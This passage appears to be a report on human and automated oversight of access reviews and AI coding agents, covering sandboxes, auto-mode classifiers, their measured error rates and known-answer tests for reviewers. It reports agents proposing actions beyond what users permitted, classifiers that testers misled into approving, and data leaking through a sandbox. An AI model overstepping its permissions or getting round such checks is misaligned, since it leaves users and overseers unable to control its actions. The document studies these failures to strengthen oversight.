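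The question about assumptions does fit the mistakes agents make. The step "remove old branches" assumes that nobody else is using the copies on the shared server, and a developer who has to state that assumption may notice that she doesn't know whether it's true. Felder and colleagues' tool instead requires the agent to list its own assumptions and mark which of them it has checked against the code.

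Sixteen developers compared the tool with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the tool, they spent longer on the review and felt more in control, and more of their requests concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. The agents had just written the plans, which contained no planted errors, so the comparison can't show what share of errors the developers would catch. A review that was longer but no better would also take more time and make developers feel more in control.

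Extra questions are at least practical when people are approving plans. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, agents ask people to approve plans far less often than single commands. A developer who answers 50 permission prompts a day would lose 25 minutes if each one required a 30-second pause, and she could avoid the delay by turning the prompts off.

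## Sending fewer decisions to people

Requiring people to give reasons or pause adds work to each decision. An organisation can also give people fewer decisions and let a date, a rule or a program settle the rest. Fatigue and fear of complaints don't affect these methods, but a mistake in one of them affects every item it handles.

### Access rights that need less review

| Method | What it uses | What it decides | Where it goes wrong |
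|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | An end date set with the grant | Removes the right unless someone renews it | Needed access lapses, or people renew from habit |
| Removal on leaving or moving | Personnel records | Removes access tied to the old job | Misses access granted separately from the job |
| Removal of unused rights | Access logs | Removes rights unused for a set period | Removes rights needed once a year |
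| Review of changes only | New grants and job changes | Which lines a reviewer gets | Leaves old mistakes in place |
| Review by risk | A risk score | How often a reviewer gets each line | Neglects rights with the wrong score |
| Recommendations | Usage, or colleagues' access | Suggests an answer to the reviewer | Unusual duties look wrong, and excess that a whole team holds looks normal |

Expiry suits access that is needed only for a limited time, and KuppingerCole recommends making it automatic for temporary increases in access. With an end date, the stand-in who kept a temporary permission to approve invoices would have lost it even if everyone had forgotten about it. But a manager can approve a renewal as carelessly as a line in a review, so most of the benefit comes from rights that nobody asks to renew. This case for expiry is based on reasoning rather than a measured catch rate.

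### Whether reviews still help when removal is automatic

Schira argues that periodic reviews add little where software already withdraws access when people leave or change roles. The software can also search continually for pairs of access rights that nobody should hold together. Such a search would have found, without any manager reading the line, that Okafor could both enter an invoice and pay it. A review may then not be worth the effort.

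The invented costs from the earlier example support him. If automatic removal eliminated 15 of the 20 excess entitlements on a list of 1,000, the base rate would fall to about 0.5%. At that rate, careful reading would cost the company more than it gains.

All this depends on the automation working. At the IRS, a misconfigured system missed some users, and only a manual review found them. Software that updates access when people change jobs may also leave unchanged any access they requested separately, which SailPoint, a vendor, says is most access. Schira himself wants companies to keep personnel data accurate and to control who can change the software's settings. A monthly check of active accounts against the list of people who have left would test the automation with far less work than asking every manager about every access right.

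### Removing rights that nobody uses

Cloud services log who uses which permission, so software can find the ones that nobody has used lately. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that shows when someone last used a permission and drafts a minimal set of permissions from the person's recent activity. The paper warns that the draft may be too strict.

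In the earlier example of 1,000 entitlements, software that removed everything unused for six months would remove 16 excess entitlements and 98 needed ones. At $500 for each excess entitlement left in place and $100 for each wrong removal, the company would save $8,000 and lose $9,800. It would save money overall if a wrong removal cost less than about $80, for instance because people could restore a removed entitlement themselves. Waiting 13 months instead of six would also preserve entitlements that people use once a year.

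*Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) describes the same trade-off between the risk of granting too much access and the effort of correcting too little. In a later test on 4.7 million AWS log events, Sanders and Yue (2019) found that automatically generated access rules produced fewer errors of both kinds than an approach based on job roles. The test counted an access right as needed if it was later used, so a misused right would also count as needed.

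Software accounts can hold far more permissions than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Together they needed 1,896 permissions and held 538,390, though only 47.7% of the applications held more than they needed. The total is so large partly because developers use wildcards, single entries that grant every permission matching a pattern. It is also easier to establish what a program needs than what a clerk needs, so a manager reviewing employees' access would probably find fewer permissions that are safe to remove.

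Practitioners and vendors report reductions but not error rates. *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (Moolrajani, 2023) reports cutting permissions per user from 75 to 32 by splitting a broad administrator role, and recommends regenerating permissions every week from 90 days of use. The figures are Moolrajani's own and don't show how often someone lost a permission they needed.

Other tools leave the decision to a person. Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes software that marks permissions "Keep" or "Remove" according to when someone last used them, and AWS offers similar recommendations. A tool that compared employees' permissions with their colleagues' would flag Okafor's payment right. The best evidence that such tools help is that the engineering company removed a larger share of permissions when reviewers had usage data, but nobody checked those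 removals. People may also start accepting recommendations without reading them, as they may with preselected answers.

### Reviewing changes and high-risk rights

Schira suggests starting a review when software detects a change in someone's role or entitlements, and reviewing the rest at fixed intervals. If 5% of rights change each quarter, the average reviewer in the European campaign would get about four lines instead of 84. But an old mistake would not trigger a review, because nothing has changed, and neither would a need that ends without any record, as when a project finishes.

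He also suggests reviewing high-risk rights quarterly and read-only rights once a year. If eight of those 84 lines are high-risk and the rest are read-only, the reviewer makes 108 decisions a year (8 × 4 + 76) instead of 336. This is the most sensible of the reductions for a company that can rank its rights reliably, because it focuses attention on the rights where a missed problem would do the most harm. Regulation limits how far companies can take it. The payment card standard, for example, requires them to review all accounts every six months.

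Schira expects smaller batches to get more thorough reviews, but he offers no measurements. Managers might just as easily spend the saved time on their other work.

### Confining the agent

An organisation can reduce permission prompts by limiting what an AI agent can reach. A sandbox is an environment that blocks a program from files and network addresses outside set boundaries. Most actions inside it can't do much harm, so nobody has to approve them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a sandbox that allows edits only in the user's workspace and denies network access by default cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

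OpenAI's agent Codex works in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode, but a separate AI agent reviewed them, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

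Both figures come from vendors, and they measure interruptions rather than harm. A sandbox still lets an agent damage the files it is allowed to edit. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* points out that data can also leak through any network connection the sandbox permits. In one case at Anthropic, files left through an address that the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Still, a persuasive request from an agent can sway a tired reviewer, but it doesn't change what the sandbox allows.

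A sandbox can also supply evidence for a decision. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that runs a command in a sandbox, reports the effects to an automated approver and then keeps or undoes them. In one case, a user asked for a project to be deployed with a particular tool. The command matched the request, but the tool also overwrote source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, whereas the system's report showed the damage. Median approval time with the report was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it.

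### Fixed rules

Users can also write rules that allow a command, deny it or always ask about it. A deny rule has the same result every time, but it can only match what appears in the command. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in plain language for Claude Code, and estimated that built-in controls could cover at most about a sixth of them. Built-in controls can't cover "Never commit secrets", for example, because a permission rule doesn't inspect file contents.

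Access reviews have the same limit. Software can enforce a rule that nobody may both enter and pay an invoice, but to enforce a rule that nobody may have more access than they need, someone must first decide what access each person needs.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode combines fixed rules with an AI classifier that judges the remaining actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code, including the business plans that previously had to turn it on. With some exceptions for protected files and especially destructive commands, it works like this:

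1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands, so those commands still reach the classifier.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory without a check.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. It withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its commands, so that neither can talk the classifier into approving.
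4. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flagged, and clears most of them.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

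At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session of harmless actions would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 actions, but wrong blocks probably cluster. If the classifier hasn't been told that a server belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to use it, and Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks such context. So when the system returns to manual approval, the person often has the information that the classifier lacked. But when the blocks are correct, she sees the agent's most dangerous proposals and can restart the agent with one careless click.

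### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026.

| | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes 95% of the wrong blocks but also leads to more misses. In a signal detection analysis of the real actions, the threshold for blocking (c) rises from −0.1 to 0.8, and the ability to tell good actions from bad ones (d′) rises from 2.9 to 3.6. These values are rough because there are only 52 dangerous cases.

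Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite shared history.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests in OpenAI's sample and caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. They say the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that testers sometimes misled it into approving.

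Independent tests with vague requests gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software tasks that left the permitted targets or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what was permitted, partly because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

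Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to find out why. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Of the 143 actions that went too far in three products, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing limit to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

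| Product | Bad actions missed: vague request | Bad actions missed: limit stated | Good actions blocked: vague request | Good actions blocked: limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For Claude Code, d′ rose from about zero to 3.4. So automated checks need the missing facts as much as the manager who reads "FIN-AP-PRL-02" does. Using a more capable model did not reliably help. Codex's check missed 77 of 84 bad actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one.

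Stating the limits also changed what the agents proposed. In 384 new runs with the limits included, no agent proposed an action that broke them. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a busy user's limits would often be incomplete or wrong. Claude Code's rates are also based on only 24 bad actions.

A check can have a good record only because the agent never proposed the actions it would have wrongly allowed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether five defences, including auto mode, would allow actions that a task didn't need, which is close to counting excess entitlements. Two of the defences left almost the same amount of unneeded power open, weighted by harm, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks with one than with the other. A stricter defence may therefore block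 useful work without improving safety.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions that would each cause a permission prompt in manual mode, and 50 of them are dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people alone caught 13.6% of dangerous actions and the check alone caught 89%. The check's wrong-block rate of 0.4% comes from Anthropic employees' real actions. The testers' wrong-rejection rate is unpublished, so this example uses the 3% rejection rate from everyday use instead.

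In the third arrangement, people see only what the check flags and may overrule it. The check would flag about 84 actions, 44.5 of them dangerous on average. Nobody has measured how people respond to these flags, so the table uses three possibilities. In the first, they reject 14.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands that the check blocked, and 3% of the harmless ones. The other two use the rates for the short description and for the linked facts from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, in which half of the requests were harmful.

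| Arrangement | Dangers missed, of 50 | Harmless actions stopped, of 9,950 | Human decisions | Assumed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.2 | 299 | 10,000 | People's wrong rejections |
| Check alone | 5.5 | 40 | 0 | None |
| People see flags, react like the testers | 43.5 | 1 | 84 | People's response to flags |
| People see flags with a short description | 30.0 | 3 | 84 | People's response to flags |
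| People see flags with linked facts | 16.3 | 6 | 84 | People's response to flags |

(The zero for the check alone leaves out any return to manual approval.)

Adding people after the check makes the result less safe in all three cases. They never see the 5.5 dangerous actions that the check allowed, so they can only release actions that it stopped. With the linked facts, they release 34 harmless actions and 11 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if stopping a harmless action does at least a third as much harm as allowing a dangerous one, which is unlikely when the agent can usually find another route.

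The check's advantage shrinks if the dangers are subtle. It misses 17% of real overreach, which would be 8.5 of the 50. Yang and colleagues measured a 54% miss rate for Claude Code during the original runs with vague requests, and at that rate the check would miss 27. People alone might do better in those cases than 13.6%, since a user knows which files are hers even if she never told the agent.

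The amount of work left for people depends on how the designers tune the check. If people replaced auto mode's second stage, they would receive about 890 flagged actions, 47 of them dangerous. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a check that can allow web requests, block them or send them for review. It sent 43.74% for review. At that rate, people would still have to make 4,374 of the 10,000 decisions.

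Adding more automated reviewers would avoid the human work but wrongly block more actions. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), two AI reviewers in sequence kept 586 legitimate approvals when no wrong approvals were allowed. Adding a third reviewer reduced that to 502.

### When the check is wrong and nobody looks

Nobody reviews the dangerous commands that an automated check misses. In manual mode, someone has a chance to notice them, but that chance is small if people respond like Anthropic's testers, who rarely caught a dangerous command that the check had allowed.

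A company can also audit some of what the check approves. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a system that approves low-risk events automatically only while recent audits support doing so. In one period, people decided 490 of 3,267 events and audited another 308, so they looked at 24.4% in total. Of the 2,777 automatic approvals, 1.48% were wrong.

An audit of 308 approvals should find four or five errors at that rate. Auditing works much less well for rare dangers. In the 10,000-action example, a random sample of 500 allowed actions would have only about a 24% chance of including any dangerous ones. Audits can show that a check regularly misinterprets vague requests, but a company needs backups and a sandbox to protect against rare disasters.

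### Deferring to the check

People may also follow the check's flags without thinking. In the example this would do little damage, because someone who confirmed every flag would get the same result as the check alone and waste the time spent on 84 decisions. It would be worse if she took the absence of a flag as proof of safety and stopped reading the finished changes.

Auto mode makes it harder for a user to thoughtlessly overrule a block in conversation. Anthropic says the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite, so a general "you can force-push" does not lift the block. This resembles requiring a reason that can be checked, although the user can still approve a retry from the list of blocked actions.

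### Who answers for the settings

When a check replaces the reviewer, responsibility shifts towards whoever sets the check. Anthropic writes auto mode's default rules, and *Auto mode config* explains how an organisation sets which code repositories, storage and domains the classifier trusts. In March the default rules blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but according to the current documentation, they now allow it unless another rule applies. A small edit like this changes the outcome for thousands of users, none of whom approved the individual actions.

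This may be fairer than blaming a reviewer who had 96 seconds per proposal. The person who sets a rule can test it beforehand, see its results across many cases and change it. But she knows less about each case, and a customer has little control over the classifier. An organisation that relies on a classifier should at least record who chose each setting and why, as it would for an access right.

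Some decisions should stay with people. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and it had already conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. An "ask" rule can enforce this review because it prompts the user even in auto mode. If 20 of the 10,000 actions were production changes, a person could spend five minutes on each and finish in 100 minutes. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 prompts would take 83 hours.

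## Testing reviewers with items whose answer is known

A reviewer who has five minutes for each production change can still approve every one without looking at it. Organisations usually track whether reviewers finish, how often they approve and how long they take, but none of these figures measures the share of bad items that reviewers catch.

Reviewers can finish a list by approving everything on it, and volume targets encourage this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. EDPS (2025) reports that many employees working on Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, processed debt notices without proper review because management put volume before accuracy. It also mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases,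 but an approval rate means little unless we also know how often the system was wrong.

Time per item is no better as a measure of review quality. The students who reviewed 160 entitlements were quick and fairly accurate, and a slow reviewer may not understand the list.

A known-answer item is a test item that an organisation places among the real ones, already knowing the correct decision. The test also counts errors that every reviewer tends to miss, unlike the statistical models that flagged suspicious approvals at the European company.

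### How to run a test

1. People who know the policy write bad items, modelled on errors from past reviews and incidents. They also choose good items that look equally unusual.
2. Software places both kinds at random among the real items.
3. The software keeps test decisions apart from real ones, so approving a bad item grants nothing and rejecting a good one removes nothing.
4. It records every decision and how long it took.
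5. Reviewers find out which test items they got wrong, and what should have given the answer away.
6. The organisation calculates the catch rate from the bad items and the wrong-rejection rate from the good ones.

A test needs good items as well as bad ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A browser game shows how often rejecting too much might produce such a score. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. Of the players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. So about four in ten of the players who caught every threat had blocked more than a fifth of the safe commands.

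The items that deserve approval shouldn't all be easy. Players blocked "rm -rf dist/", which only deletes old build files, 45% of the time. A test whose good items were all as obviously harmless as "git status" would miss most wrong rejections.

### Threat images at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that projects an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on whether they found it. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

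At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. This probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because some projections look wrong. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they considered 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

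Even so, the unrealistic images can't explain most of the result. If screeners caught every one of them, they must still have caught 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. Screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test, so the results are useful for comparing screeners. But the 88% covers only bags with a threat in them, so it doesn't measure how often screeners stop harmless bags.

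The system may also help screeners find more threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't check much because performance data on the system are classified.

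### Test questions in crowd work

Websites that pay many people for small tasks, such as labelling pictures, use known-answer items to find workers who guess. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a project in which workers judged statements that a program had extracted from online data. Each set of questions included one test question. A worker who got it wrong was not paid for the set, and the researchers discarded the other answers in it. The correct answer was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", which exposed workers who always gave the same answer.

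That penalty would be too harsh for an access review. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of bad items would miss a single bad test item one time in five, and someone would then have to redo her whole list.

Research on crowd work also offers practical advice on using test questions. *Swift Linked Data Miner* cites a recommendation that 10% to 20% of the questions be tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, or about nine for 84 access rights. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that workers were most precise when the test questions were evenly distributed.

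According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), when the same few test questions recur, crowdsourcing workers can collectively identify them and then pay more attention to them than to the rest. Managers reviewing access in one company could easily do the same, so each campaign needs new test items.

### Whether testing also improves detection

Testing reviewers can change how they perform. Test items that should be rejected make errors more common among the items reviewed, which weakens the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues studied this in four experiments with students who searched for letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students looked for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 test displays, with feedback after each, helped them find more of the real Ts. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

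In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the test displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In the fourth experiment, 80% of the test displays contained one letter and 20% contained the other, and only about half of the 81 students got feedback.

| Share of real targets found | Without test displays | With test displays |
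|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of the test displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of the test displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the first gain was statistically significant. It appeared with and without feedback, so the higher frequency of targets was enough to produce it. Feedback may have helped students find the rarer letter, since detection of that letter improved slightly in the group with feedback and not at all in the other. Students with feedback also found more targets overall, 75% against 68%. But that average includes a round in which nobody got feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

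Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′ because false alarms were too rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with a harder task, a simulation of cancer screening done by volunteers. In the usual arrangement, two people examined each image and 4% of the images contained a target. In the new one, one person examined each image, and extra test images raised the share with targets to 44%. People found more targets under the new arrangement but also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing gain in d′, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

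They also describe studies of the short bursts of frequent targets mentioned earlier. In two of these studies, one with professional cervical cancer screeners and one with baggage screeners, the bursts raised d′ and lowered the threshold for reporting a target. The effect of a burst faded within a few dozen images.

For access reviews, this suggests spreading test items through the whole list and covering every kind of error that matters. If a company tests only with employees who have left, its reviewers may become good at spotting them but no better at spotting Okafor's old payment right.

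An organisation that only wants to measure reviewers' performance should give each reviewer very few test items, so that their expectations hardly change. Improving performance takes many more test items, but reviewers then come to expect frequent errors, and the catch rate measured under those conditions may fall when the test items stop.

### How many test items are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 5 of 20 bad test items. Her measured catch rate is 25%, but her true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, is

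[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 20, this gives (0.346 ± 0.213) ÷ 1.192, or about 11% to 47%.

| Bad test items caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% |
| 100 of 400 | 25% | 21% to 29% |

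Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many items.

A test with 20 items therefore can't rank individual reviewers. If 100 reviewers all had a true catch rate of 25%, about nine of them would catch two items or fewer by chance, and about ten would catch eight or more. A manager might retrain the first group and praise the second, although the two groups were equally good. At the next test, the first group would probably do better and the second worse, so the retraining would seem to have worked.

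A small test can still identify extreme cases. A reviewer who approves all 20 bad items very probably has a catch rate below 16%. But for most purposes, it is better to combine the results of many reviewers, as Anthropic did when it showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers.

### Rechecking a random sample of approvals

The second method is the random recheck suggested earlier, in which experts work out the right answers for a sample of real approvals. If a share q of all approvals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 0.99%, so an organisation that finds none can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals are wrong. For any sample of n approvals without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

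One per cent sounds reassuring, but it may still be most of the problem. In the European campaign, reviewers approved 67,116 entitlements and removed 887. If 1% of the approvals were wrong, they missed 671 excess entitlements. Even if every removal was correct, their catch rate would be

887 ÷ (887 + 671) = 57%

To show that the reviewers caught at least 90%, the company would need to recheck about 2,040 approvals and find no errors. If it also rechecked some removals, it could estimate how many of those were wrong.

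The number of items matters much more than the percentage of the list. For example, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling 10% of decision logs. That would be about 6,700 approvals in the European campaign, far more than most purposes require, but only eight from a manager with 84 lines.

The people who recheck must know more than the original reviewer and shouldn't see her answer. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a careful recheck of this kind, using 400 cases drawn at random from 6,913 accepted test cases about rules and decisions. Three people judged each case separately, without seeing the reference answers or each other's, and only then discussed their disagreements. If the experts who recheck recognise only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 approvals shows only that fewer than about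 2% of approvals are wrong.

Disagreement among the experts can also reveal an unclear rule. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) illustrates this with invented data on three reviewers who answer several questions about each product. The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another. A company should rewrite a question like the second before blaming anyone for a wrong answer.

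Rechecking measures errors that actually occurred, so there is no doubt that the items were realistic. But it finds few errors when errors are rare, and it finds them too late to undo some of an agent's commands.

### When the measured rate misleads

The most serious weakness of known-answer items is that reviewers may catch the planted errors and miss the real ones. In the browser game, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that tried to access credentials and other things outside the task. They approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. The name sounds harmless, but players could see in the agent's log, just above the prompt, that the command would send data to an outside server. A company that tested its reviewers only with obviously destructive commands would conclude that they were quite good.

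The best protection against misleading results is to use test errors that closely resemble real mistakes and to report a separate catch rate for each kind. The test should include subtle errors, even though they make the results look worse, because a test with only visible failures wouldn't show how often people miss hidden ones, as they did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Test items also take time. Two extra lines per reviewer would add about four hours of work in total for the European company's 855 reviewers at eight seconds a line, or 57 hours at two minutes a line.

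Secret tests may also make staff distrust the company. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the test images because nobody could deceive professional radiologists for long. A company can likewise tell staff that there will be test items without saying which. If results are poor, it should check the list, the tool and the instructions for faults before blaming anyone, especially as the numbers are too small to rank people. It should also reveal each test item soon after the decision. Otherwise, a reviewer might reject a real attack but not report it, assuming it was a test.

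### A test for an access review

Suppose a company wants to test all 855 reviewers in a campaign like the European one. Each reviewer gets one bad and one good test item. A manager knows her team and would notice an invented employee, so the bad item has to attach a false entitlement to a real person. For example, the list might show that Okafor can release supplier payments when the company has already removed that right. The application's owner confirms beforehand that nobody in Okafor's job should have it.

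The good item is a real entitlement that Okafor's department has recently confirmed he needs. If the manager rejects it, the tool delays the removal until someone has checked. When she submits the list, the tool shows her which two lines were tests, partly so that she doesn't suspect Okafor of anything. The company also labels the false line in the audit file, which would otherwise record a right he didn't have.

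Suppose reviewers reject 214 of the 855 bad items and three of the 855 good ones. The catch rate is 25%, with an interval of 22% to 28%, and the wrong-rejection rate is about 0.4%. Together with the share of real entitlements that reviewers removed, these rates give an estimate of the base rate that the campaign's own records could not provide:

base rate = (share removed − wrong-rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-rejection rate)

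Reviewers removed 1.3% of entitlements, so the estimated share that was excess is 3.9%, or about 2,600 entitlements. Reviewers would have missed nearly 2,000 of these. Uncertainty about the wrong-rejection rate alone makes anything from about 1% to 5% plausible. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If reviewers catch only 5% of real errors, the base rate is about 20%, close to the specialists' 22.8%. The company should therefore also recheck a few hundred approvals, enough to easily distinguish 4% from 20%.

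The same test can compare two review designs. If a random half of the reviewers saw when each right was last used, and their catch rate was 35% instead of 25%, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Their decisions on the good items would show whether they also rejected more rights that should stay. Nobody checked this when the finance and engineering companies added outside information to their reviews.

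### A test for an AI approval queue

In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor suggested airport threat projection as a model for testing people who oversee automated decisions. Its 2026 checklist for EU institutions includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond. Neither document names an institution that does this. Anthropic's experiment is the closest published example, but it was a single study of hired testers. No organisation appears to have published results from regular tests of the staff who approve its AI agents' actions.

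At a company whose staff approve 1,000 agent requests a week, the software could add 20 bad and 20 good test requests, in matched pairs that differ in one decisive fact. Both requests in a pair might ask to send "report.csv" to the auditor, but one file contains summary totals and the other contains raw invoice rows. The two versions would go to different reviewers. Reviewers who ignore where the file came from would approve both versions equally often, so their d′ would be zero. People in the earlier experiment took 33 seconds over linked facts. At that rate, the 40 test requests would add about 22 minutes of work a week for the whole team.

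Approving a test request must not trigger any real action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a test whose failure can change a live system "converts a test into an incident". The company should therefore make the "approve" button on a test request only record the decision in a log.

Testing should also check, in a separate environment, that the approval queue itself works, because even a reviewer who catches every bad action is no protection if the agent can act without her. Testers can follow a rejected action to confirm that it isn't carried out by another route, and change an approved action to see whether it needs a new approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an audit in which a queue built to reserve certain decisions for people failed.

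After five weeks, the company would have results for 100 bad test requests, enough to tell a catch rate of 25% from one of 50%. After 20 weeks it would have 400, enough to roughly estimate the catch rate for each of four kinds of error. If reviewers miss most errors of one kind, the company can show the decisive fact more prominently and test again, or block that kind of action with a rule instead of asking reviewers.
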